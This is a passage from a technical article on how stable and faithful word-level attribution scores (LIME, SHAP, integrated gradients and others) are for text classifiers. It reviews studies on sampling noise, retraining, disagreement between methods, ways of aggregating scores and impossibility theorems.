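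Another option is to train the classifier to be more robust. Training on reworded copies with the same label encourages the same prediction for each version, but the classifier can still rely on different words to reach it. Penalizing differences between explanations targets the scores directly, but requires computing explanations at every training step. Like training on masked text, both approaches produce a new classifier, so they don't help with an existing one. A strong enough penalty might also make the classifier less sensitive to negation and other context that should change a word's score.

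Work since 2023 has also produced guarantees about the prediction. Suppose an explanation selects a few words, and the classifier predicts "positive" when it sees only those. The guarantee is that the prediction will stay positive if up to r of the hidden words are revealed.

One way to guarantee that revealing more words won't change the prediction is to average the classifier's probabilities over many copies of the text, each of which keeps every visible word with probability λ. Revealing another word affects only the copies that keep it, so no class's average probability can change by more than λ. If "positive" leads by g, each revealed word can reduce the lead by at most 2λ, so the prediction can't change after r words are revealed if r < g/(2λ). With a lead of 0.6 and λ = 0.25, the guarantee covers one word. With λ = 0.1 it covers two, but a typical copy then keeps only a tenth of the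 visible words, which is likely to make the classifier less accurate. The classifier also has to process many copies for each prediction.

A guarantee that a word is enough for a prediction doesn't make the word's score stable. It covers the predicted class when words are added to one text, but not the size of the score or texts with different words. For example, "great" could come with this guarantee for a positive prediction in both "great film" and "great movie", but score 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

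## How much does a score depend on the method, its random sampling and the training run?

A word's score can change even when the text stays the same, because the program draws different random samples, someone retrains the classifier, or a user switches to another attribution method.

### Random sampling

LIME and the usual approximations of SHAP estimate averages from random samples, so their scores have a margin of error. In the toy classifier from earlier, the exact Shapley value for "good" in "not good" is 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. If a program estimates this value from n random orders, each order gives 2 or −1 with equal probability. These results have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the estimate has a standard error of 1.5/√n.

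| Orders sampled | Standard error | Chance that "good" gets a negative score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | practically zero |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. (Nobody would sample for a two-word text, which has only two orders, but long texts leave no choice.)

Sampling error is most likely to change the order of words whose scores are close. If two words' true scores are 0.02 apart and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, they are ranked in the wrong order in 24% of runs. Taking four times as many samples reduces this to 8%, and taking sixteen times as many reduces it to 0.2%. Two words whose scores are 0.2 apart practically never swap. The top of a ranking can therefore be reliable even when the rest is not, if the top words' scores are far enough apart.

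When Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged IMDB reviews, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. Longer lists are less stable. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured the Jaccard overlap between the top quarters of the scores. They compared hiding individual tokens with hiding whole sentences. On IMDB, the overlap was typically 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences, depending on the classifier. Overlap cannot exceed 100%, so the typical overlap for tokens was at most 38%, meaning that at most about 55% of the top tokens recurred from one run to another. Two random quarters would have an overlap of about 14%.

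Scores vary less when the program scores whole sentences, because a review has fewer sentences than tokens. The program drew 2,648 altered copies of a 300-token review, fewer than nine per token. A review of 11 sentences has only 2,048 possible copies, about as many as the program draws. When *More Than Words* added up the token scores within each sentence instead of scoring sentences directly, the sentence rankings often varied more than the token rankings.

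Fixing the random seed makes SHAP and LIME return the same scores every time, which hides the sampling error without reducing it. Running the method several times with different seeds shows how large the error is, and averaging the scores from R runs divides it by √R.

### How far down a ranking can one go?

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn repeated runs into a cut-off for the ranking:

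1. Run the method many times on the same input and collect each feature's scores.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each feature's scores, and rank the features by their average score.
3. For two features with curves p and q, compute the distance d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q)/∫max(p, q). It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap.
4. Find the largest k for which every pair among the top k features has a distance of at least l. The main experiments use l = 0.9.

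If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the distance between them is 2 − 1/Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This distance reaches 0.9 when Δ is 2.67σ. If the errors are independent, two features this far apart swap rank order in about 3% of runs.

Suppose LIME gives "superb" an average of 0.40, "funny" 0.30 and "cast" 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The required gap is 0.08. "Superb" and "funny" are far enough apart, but "funny" and "cast" are not, so k is 2. The definition compares only features within the top k, so it doesn't guarantee second place, and "cast" would still outrank "funny" in about 12% of runs. Conti and colleagues also define a group test, which ignores the order within the top group and requires every feature in it to be far enough from every feature outside it. With LIME on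 data about customers who cancel a service, the top six features passed this test in about 60% of cases and the top four in about 30%. A larger group can be more stable than a smaller one if its cut-off falls in a wide gap between scores.

The cut-off k applies to a single run. In the example, the average of 50 runs has a standard error of only 0.004, which is small enough to separate "funny" from "cast" easily. A ranking based on that average can therefore be trusted beyond the top k words.

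All of these experiments used tables with fixed columns. SHAP's k was usually at least as large as LIME's, and on two of the four datasets SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. k is likely to be lower for text, because it fell in a test with artificial data as more features shared the same range of importance, and a long review contains hundreds of tokens with scores near zero. k also does not measure faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same wrong numbers would get the highest possible k.

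### Training the classifier again

Zafar and colleagues studied retraining with four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, and their smaller distilled versions) and four datasets (SST-2, IMDB, financial headlines, and short biographies labeled by profession). For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the top layers. The two classifiers agreed on 88% to 98% of test predictions. They made a third, "untrained" classifier by replacing the first one's top layers with random weights.

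The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the top quarters of the tokens, for texts that both classifiers assigned to the same class. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

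An overlap of 65% means that 79% of the top tokens are the same, but 65% is an average, and the overlap varies widely between texts. One SST-2 sentence praises a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both BERT classifiers labeled it positive. By the gradient norm, the first classifier's top tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were in both lists, an overlap of 20%.

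The second column looks worse for the gradient methods. If an explanation reflects what a classifier has learned, random top layers should change it much more than retraining does. But the name "untrained" is misleading. The untrained BERT classifier was right on 21% of SST-2 sentences, where guessing would be right on about half, so reversing its answers would make it right on 79%. Its encoder evidently still separated positive from negative sentences, and the random layers happened to swap the labels.

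A gradient norm has no sign, so reversing a classifier's logit does not change it. Zafar and colleagues also used norms for integrated gradients, which removes the sign there too. They kept the signs of SHAP scores, so a reversal would change SHAP's top words. Signs may therefore explain part of the gap between SHAP and the other methods. A fairer test would also randomize the encoder, which Zafar and colleagues suggest for future work.

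They also masked tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changed. For the untrained BERT classifier on SST-2, this took 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order and 49% in random order. They sensibly conclude that removal tests need an untrained classifier for comparison. A network with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words, so the result doesn't count against SHAP. It does mean that a good removal score isn't evidence that the classifier has learned the task.

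SHAP's 65% may also be too high. For BERT on IMDB, the explanations for the two trained classifiers overlapped by 68%, but the reruns in *More Than Words* imply that repeated explanations for a single classifier typically overlap by at most 38%. Overlap between two classifiers should not be higher than overlap between reruns on one classifier. It was higher here possibly because the comparison used the same random copies for both classifiers, which gave both explanations similar sampling errors.

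*More Than Words* repeated the retraining test with sentences as units. For BERT on IMDB, the top quarter of the sentences was identical after retraining in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of the tokens never was. Exact agreement is easier with sentences, though, because there are fewer of them. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and there are only 28 possible pairs. Sentences also did better on medical abstracts with all four encoders. But on Wikipedia articles, which the classifiers labeled as promotional or neutral, the overlap was 4 to 25 points higher for tokens.

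Experiments that retrain a classifier and explain it with SHAP mix the effects of retraining with sampling noise. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, separated the two on a table of tumor measurements with 30 columns. They explained one small neural network 20 times with different random background data, and then explained 20 retrained networks. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. Retraining made 87% of pairs unstable. Sampling alone made 11% unstable, which fell to 4% with four times as much background data. Retraining mattered more here, but 30 columns are much easier to sample than the 300 tokens of a movie review.

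### A hundred classifiers and 42 readers

People also disagree about which words matter, so some disagreement between classifiers may be acceptable. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of disagreement. They trained CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, to tell news from opinion, repeating the training 100 times on the same 8,000 newspaper articles with different random seeds. They then explained the classifiers' predictions for ten short excerpts, and asked 42 people to classify the same excerpts and highlight the words that decided their choice.

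The attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. It involves no random sampling, so the same network always gives the same scores for an excerpt. Any difference between two explanations of an excerpt must come from the training run.

For eight of the ten excerpts, all 100 classifiers predicted the same class. Bogaert and colleagues correlated each classifier's explanation with the average of all the others. The correlations were about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion pieces. Pairs of explanations agree less than this, because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each one. If every two explanations have a correlation of r, the correlation of one with the average of many others is about √r. The results therefore correspond to correlations between pairs of explanations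 of about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion pieces.

Readers showed the opposite pattern and agreed more on opinion pieces, perhaps because these contain obvious markers of subjectivity. When Bogaert and colleagues kept only the most important word of each explanation, similarity fell for both groups, but it fell much further for the classifiers, and readers agreed more than the classifiers did.

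Part of this difference arises because people chose among four levels of importance, while the method gives every token its own number. Rounding the classifiers' scores to the same four levels brought the results closer to the human ones. The excerpts may also have favored the readers, because all ten came from a set that the first 26 annotators had classified unanimously.

The comparison doesn't establish how much variation is acceptable. Two classifiers can arrive at the same prediction in different ways. But a company that replaces its classifier with a retrained copy will usually present it as the same product, so its users have no reason to expect different explanations for the same predictions.

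### Why no single ranking fits every training run

One might hope to find a better method whose ranking stays the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues prove that this is impossible under certain conditions. They consider global importance, with one non-negative number φ_j(f) for each feature j in a trained model f, and define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
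- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The main assumption is that for some pair of features, training can produce a model f with φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and another model f′ with φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′). The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must place one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j first for f′ too. But if it is faithful to f′, it must place k first, which is a contradiction.

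Take two words that always occur together, such as "Los" and "Angeles", in a classifier that adds up word weights. One training run might give them weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and another 0.5 and 1.5. The two classifiers make the same prediction for every text in the dataset, but no single ranking of the two words is right for both.

This result follows almost directly from its assumption, since one fixed order can't match two models that order a pair of features differently. The paper is more informative about when such disagreement occurs. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either, then swapping them in any model gives an equally good model with the opposite order. Each order then occurs in half of all training runs. Caraker and colleagues checked the central theorem by computer in the proof language Lean.

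Two correlated features are likely to change order between retrained models only if their importance is also similar. In the tumor data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a dataset of loans, two features with a correlation of 0.86 kept their order because one was about three times as important as the other.

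Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics. The models were ensembles of decision trees that received TF-IDF values for up to 1,000 words and ignored word order. The highest-scoring word was unstable in 60% of documents, and the top three in 91%. But the overall rankings were similar (average Spearman correlation 0.905), and only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. The most unstable pair was "eternal" and "hell", with a correlation of only 0.37.

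The top words may have changed because several words in a document have nearly the same score, so a small change in the model is enough to put another one first. Collinearity is a less likely explanation and probably isn't the main one, since most words in such a collection are only weakly correlated.

The short proof also applies to transformers and to word scores in a single text. If two retrained classifiers order two words of a review differently, no fixed ranking of those words is faithful to both. The overlap figures from Zafar and colleagues show that rankings do change in this way. The prediction that interchangeable features swap in half of all runs is harder to extend, because two words in a sentence have different positions and pretrained embeddings and so aren't interchangeable when training starts. Caraker and colleagues say that a formal result for attention in transformers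 would need different axioms.

Their own experiment with transformers is small. They trained DistilBERT five times on 2,000 sentences from SST-2 and ranked tokens by the attention they received, which is not one of the attribution methods discussed here. In ten test sentences, 14.5% of neighboring token pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad", and the average rank correlation was 0.956. Five training runs are too few to estimate how often any particular pair changes order.

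One option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of many retrained models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. For the closest pair in the tumor data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of changes from 45% to 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average of 50 contained the same models. Averaging also means that the explanation no longer describes a single model. If a bank uses one model to reject an applicant, the average over 50 others may not show which features led to the rejection.

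### Do the methods agree with one another?

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) explained the same predictions with several methods and compared the word rankings. They trained each classifier three times and used 500 test texts for each version. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. It ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the average τ for SST-2 before the slash and for IMDB after it. Deep SHAP approximates SHAP using DeepLIFT.

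| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

For DistilBERT on SST-2, LIME and integrated gradients order 64% of word pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings. Agreement is much higher for the BiLSTM, possibly because it comes closer to an additive classifier, which sums word weights. All of these methods should agree on an additive classifier if they use comparable baselines.

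Neely and colleagues argue that low correlations don't discredit the methods. In their example, a critic calls a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The methods' heatmaps look fairly similar, and nearly all of them highlight "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. Small differences among unimportant words can outweigh agreement on the important ones. Neely and colleagues also doubt that every prediction has a single ideal ranking.

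This defense works for LIME and integrated gradients, which measure different things, but not for the last row of the table. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but for DistilBERT on SST-2 they order only 52% of word pairs the same way, so at least one of them must be a poor approximation. In the mosaic test by Mariotti and colleagues, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT did no better than chance on versions of DistilBERT, while LIME and integrated gradients did well. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from methods that don't work on this kind of network.

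Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuition. This selects for plausible explanations, so if a classifier relies on a strange cue, the judges may reject the explanation that reveals it.

Attribution methods sometimes identify the same phrase but select different words in it. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) applied six methods to a DistilBERT classifier that decides how two sentences relate logically. In short phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient almost always selected the noun, and in about half of those cases gradient × input selected "the". Attributions also depend on the classifier. According to Kamp and colleagues, Lai and colleagues found in 2019 that an LSTM and two other kinds of classifier favored different parts of speech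 on the same task.

Kamp and colleagues counted two methods as agreeing if they selected any word in the same phrase. On their scale, where 0.5 means that two selections have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical, average agreement rose from 0.61 for words to 0.69 for phrases. They give chance levels of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, which would mean that the improvement is real.

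But those chance levels assume that each method selects four words. The methods selected a varying number, often more, which makes chance agreement more likely. Kamp and colleagues also report a better baseline, in which they shuffled each method's own scores. It averages about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, and the methods' actual agreement is only about 0.03 higher in both cases. The methods do select different words within the same phrase, but it is doubtful that they agree much better on phrases than on words once chance is accounted for. Even if they did, the choice of word within a phrase would matter for sentiment, because in "great film", "great" expresses the opinion and "film" names what it is about.

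### Does stability belong to the model or to the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. Their evidence comes from three networks they trained to recognize lung diseases in chest X-rays. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after the last phase of training, using only images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

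| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, so a developer could choose the method that makes a network look more stable. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to require makers of medical products to name the method they use.

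Different methods measure different things, so they need not agree. In "not good", the deletion score of "good" is −1 and its Shapley value is 0.5, and both are correct. Elangovan and Ting accept this, but say it supports their case, because a result from one method then can't establish stability in general. They are right that the method must be named, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs a second one. Someone who only wants to know what happens when a word is deleted can test the stability of deletion scores, and gains little from learning that gradients behave differently. Variation between reruns can't be excused this way, because the question is the same each time.

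The title also goes too far if it means that the model has no consistent effect of its own, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. The pattern is even clearer in the retraining figures for text from Zafar and colleagues, where DistilBERT had the highest overlap with all four methods on all four datasets. Its size may be the reason, or the training settings, since Zafar and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of encoder layers to train (none or the last two) for each classifier. The method still matters in these figures. On SST-2, RoBERTa had the lowest overlap of the four encoders by integrated gradients, at 37%, but the second highest by SHAP, at 65%.

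## Can scores from many sentences be combined into a property of the model?

A common word can have thousands of scores, one for each occurrence, even with one classifier and one attribution method. Ranking words by their importance to the classifier requires reducing each word's scores to a single number, and different ways of doing this put very different words at the top.

### Sums, means and absolute values

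For a word w that occurs n times, the usual candidates for global importance are:

- the sum of absolute scores, Σ |a_w(x)|;
- LIME's square-root rule, √(Σ |a_w(x)|);
- the mean score, μ_w = (1/n) Σ a_w(x);
- the mean absolute score, (1/n) Σ |a_w(x)|.

The square-root rule ranks words in the same order as the sum, because a larger sum always has a larger square root. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the rule for choosing explanations in submodular pick. They tested whether the selected explanations helped users, but not whether the ranking of words was right.

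Positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged. If "unpredictable" scores +0.5 in 50 film reviews, where it praises the plot, and −0.5 in 50 car reviews, where it criticizes the steering, its mean score is 0.

| Word | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| unpredictable | +0.5 in half, −0.5 in half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
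| Tuesday | 0 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Unpredictable" has a mean score similar to that of a word the classifier ignores, and a mean absolute score similar to that of "superb". The mean and the standard deviation together separate all three words, but no single column does.

People typically combine SHAP scores by taking the mean absolute score for each feature, and discard features for which it is small, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). But a small mean doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the word. The classifier in the earlier example outputs 1 for "great" alone, 0 for "hardly" alone and −1 for both. If "great" never occurs without "hardly" in a collection, the Shapley value of "great" is 0 in every text, so its mean absolute score is also 0. Yet deleting "great" from any text that contains it raises the output from −1 to 0.

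All four numbers also depend on the collection of texts. In the toy classifier F = 2·good − 3·not·good, the Shapley value of "good" is 2 without "not" and 0.5 with it. The mean is 1.85 if one in ten texts containing "good" also contains "not", and 1.25 if half do. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the mean describes how it treats the word in that collection.

Sampling noise also distorts absolute scores, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If the true score of "the" is always 0 and LIME's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, its mean absolute score is about 0.04. Over 5,000 occurrences, these errors add up to 200, while 40 occurrences of "superb" at 0.5 add up to only 20. The sum and the square-root rule would therefore rank "the" first, although the classifier ignores it.

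### Testing the rankings by removing words

In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) compared several ways of combining LIME scores into a global ranking of words, to find which best describes a classifier. They removed words from each test text in ranked order, since a good ranking should make the probability of the predicted class fall quickly. The classifiers were an LSTM trained on review sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp (85% accurate) and a convolutional network trained on 20 Newsgroups (about 75%).

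Removing words by LIME's square-root rule did only slightly better than removing random words. The first words removed, which should matter most, had no more effect than random ones. The mean absolute score did clearly better on both tasks.

They also proposed a class-aware rule, which lowers a word's importance if its scores are spread over several classes. It works as follows:

1. For each class c, apply the square-root rule to the texts that the classifier assigns to c.
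2. Divide each result by the total over all classes, which gives shares p_c.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is 0 if one class has everything and largest if all classes have equal shares.
4. Multiply the word's overall square-root importance by 1 − (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min), where H_min and H_max are the smallest and largest entropies of any word.

This rule performed best on 20 Newsgroups, while the mean absolute score was slightly better on sentiment. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. With only two classes, a score against one class is also a score for the other, so each explanation covers both classes.

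Because the rule uses absolute scores, it can also wrongly penalize words in sentiment classification. Suppose the absolute scores of "great" sum to 81 in reviews classified as positive and 9 in reviews classified as negative. The square roots are 9 and 3, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If entropies range from 0 to 1, "great" keeps only 19% of its importance. But in the negative reviews, "great" may have counted against the negative label. It would then have pushed toward "positive" in both groups and should not be penalized.

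### A correction for common and rare words

The mean can favor rare words, unlike the sum, which favors frequent ones. A word that occurs once, with a high score, gets a high mean because it has no other scores to lower the average. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) proposes a probabilistic rule to avoid both biases.

They use Anchors instead of LIME. Here a word is an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when a language model replaces other words at random but leaves that word in place. For texts that the classifier assigns to one class, let A⁺ be the number of times a word is an anchor and A⁻ the number of times it isn't. The rule assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α. Genuine anchors follow an unknown distribution q over words, while false anchors follow the same distribution p as ordinary words. A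 word's expected share of all anchors is then αq + (1 − α)p. Solving for q gives

q = (1/α) × (share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (share of all non-anchors).

Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so q is twice the word's share of anchors minus its share of non-anchors. (They adjust the results to remove negative values, which doesn't affect the ranking.) In an invented collection with 1,000 anchors and 10,000 non-anchors, the rules give:

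| Word | A⁺ | A⁻ | Square root of A⁺ | Average, A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 700 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| great | 30 | 20 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.058 |
| farewell | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root puts "the" first and the average puts "farewell" first. Only q puts "great" first.

The real word lists show a similar pattern. For one class of toy reviews in a spam-detection task, the square-root list included "it", "the" and "to", and the average list included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The new rule's list included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "it" and "would".

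Mor and colleagues tested the rules on two collections of tweets and two of product reviews, using DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and found consistent results with BERT and logistic regression. They deleted every occurrence of the top 20 words on each list and measured how far the class's probability fell. The new rule did well throughout, but the square-root and class-aware rules did about as well, and the average did worst.

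This result seems to contradict the earlier study, where the average beat the square-root rule. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies tested the rankings. Van der Linden and colleagues removed several of the highest-ranked words in each text, so a rare word at the top of the overall ranking affected only the few texts that contained it. Mor and colleagues deleted the same 20 words from the whole collection. If most of those words are rare, nearly all texts stay unchanged and the probability hardly falls. The average can therefore rank words reasonably well within a text and still be a poor way to choose the 20 that matter most overall. The studies also used different attribution methods, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

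Combining scores from many explanations reduces the effect of random errors in any single one. Mor and colleagues found that they could accept less certainty about each anchor, which saved time and usually improved the final list. Combining scores does not remove systematic errors or anything peculiar to the one training run that produced the classifier.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

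People also combine scores into word lists for studying language, such as the words that distinguish two political parties. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a Swedish version of BERT to tell whether a parliamentary speech came from the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The model was right 78% of the time, while two people who tried 100 speeches were right on 58% and 56%. For each correctly classified speech in another set of 2,000, the researchers took the ten words with the strongest LIME scores and sorted them by party using the sign of the score. They then divided each word's total score by its number of occurrences.

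The resulting list for the Moderates began with "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency" (single words in Swedish) and ended with words such as "as" and "one". By contrast, the examples that submodular pick selected were full of stop words. Saynova and colleagues prefer the list with political terms because social scientists can interpret it more easily. But a classifier may use small differences in how often the parties say "also", and the researchers' simpler logistic regression model did give that word weight. The list's readability is not evidence that the classifier relies most on political terms. The list is also based only on speeches that the classifier got right. One term, "the budget bill", appeared on both parties' lists, presumably because its effect depends on the context.

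Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, distinguish between "explaining the model", which means finding out what a classifier uses, and "explaining the world", which means learning about the people who wrote the texts. A correct attribution can do the first without doing the second. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other popular methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the correct label.

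For example, suppose some reviews contain an advertisement with the words "great" and "sponsored", and that it appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. A classifier could add 1 for each "great" and subtract 1 for each "sponsored", which cancels the advertisement's effect on the score and leaves only the genuine praise. The score of −1 for "sponsored" correctly describes the classifier, but it doesn't mean that sponsored reviews are more negative.

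Geng and colleagues wanted lists that explain the world, so they judged each list by how well it predicts labels and how sensible it looks to people. They made lists from simple classifiers, which average the words' embeddings and ignore word order, and from transformers, which process words in context. To use a list as a classifier, they averaged the scores of the words in a text and fitted a cutoff. The next table gives F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, for each classifier and then for its list. The last column gives the share of frequent words on the sentiment lists that raters considered relevant to the sentiment.

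| Source of the list | Same collections | Other collections | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.791 / 0.779 | 0.687 / 0.684 | 60% |
| Small neural network | 0.787 / 0.763 | 0.657 / 0.654 | 64% |
| DistilBERT, masking | 0.825 / 0.761 | 0.755 / 0.650 | 56% |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 0.825 / 0.758 | 0.755 / 0.641 | 35% |
| RoBERTa, masking | 0.851 / 0.754 | 0.768 / 0.617 | 35% |
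| RoBERTa, SHAP | 0.851 / 0.774 | 0.768 / 0.649 | 36% |

RoBERTa is the best classifier in the table, but on other collections its lists do worse than those of the simple classifiers. The difference between a classifier and its list measures how much predictive power is lost when each word gets one fixed number. The linear classifier loses almost none because it already treats words nearly additively. RoBERTa loses 0.08 to 0.10 on the same collections and 0.12 to 0.15 on others.

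The raters' judgments are weaker evidence about the classifiers. Geng and colleagues imagine a network for which "food" and "!" have the highest Shapley values in "The food was pretty and tasty!" If the network really depends on those tokens, a faithful list should include them, and raters would probably dislike it. Geng and colleagues describe the importance of words in context as highly unstable but leave the question of how unstable to future work. Their lists from context-aware classifiers correlated only weakly to moderately with one another (0.11 to 0.63 on average), but the lists came from different classifiers and methods, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of context.

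### Can a score predict what happens when the input changes?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a positive score to predict that more of the feature would raise the output can be no better than guessing, though many people read scores this way. The result applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

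The theorem concerns inputs that can vary continuously and a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Suppose someone sees the attributions for one input and must decide whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Let s be the probability of answering "rises" for a model where it rises, and t the probability of answering "falls" for a model where it falls, each taken for the least favorable model in the class. Then

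s + t ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No way of reading the scores can guarantee more.

Two functions of a single feature v are enough to show why. Take a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1.

- The first function is F(v) = v, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 2 as v goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −5, so that it is 1 at v = 1.

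Both functions change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness gives v a score of 1 in each case. But a small increase in v raises the first function and lowers the second. Someone who sees only the score must answer "raises" with the same probability for both functions, so their probabilities of being right about each add up to 1. The example extends to models with many inputs, because SHAP and integrated gradients still give v a score of 1 if we add the same function of the other features to both.

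Because of saturation, a feature can have a high score even when the model isn't sensitive to it near the input. The model can also be sensitive to a feature whose score is zero. For example, a function could rise and then return to 0 at v = 1, where its slope may be steep.

One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and the scores may be much more reliable for trained classifiers. LIME and integrated gradients usually beat random scores in removal tests, so their scores carry information about what happens when a word is removed. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained models, but using tabular and image data, not text. They show that even in a much simpler class of models, the sign of a score can mislead at least a quarter of the time.

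It also matters which change a user has in mind. SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, and in the example they get that comparison exactly right. The plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness, gives the correct slopes of 1 and −5. A word is either present or absent, so removing it is often closer to the baseline comparison than to a slight increase in a feature's value. The theorem doesn't directly cover such discrete changes, but the toy classifier shows that a similar error can occur with whole words. In "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.5, but removing the word raises the logit by 1.

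*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that simpler models don't avoid the problem, because attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of features that belong together. It considers this bleaker than the result from Bilodeau and colleagues, which allows functions with many straight segments. But the two results describe different failures. *Sum-of-Parts* shows that separate scores for each feature can't model what such a function does, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that a score can't reveal a function's behavior near the input. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead. For "not good", one score for the whole phrase would avoid dividing −1 between two words, but it would no longer describe "good" on its own.

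Assumptions about the model can make an explanation more useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the classifier's possible functions more than the prediction alone does. This is a stronger requirement than faithfulness, because an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but not informative. In the example with the feature v, if we knew in advance that the function never changes direction, we could rule out the second function, and the score would then give the right answer.

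Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Evaluating F at v = 1 and v = 1.01 is enough to distinguish the first two functions.

### Inserting and swapping words

The same approach works for a claim such as "this classifier treats 'good' as praise". A researcher inserts the word into many sentences, or swaps it for another word, and records how the output changes each time.

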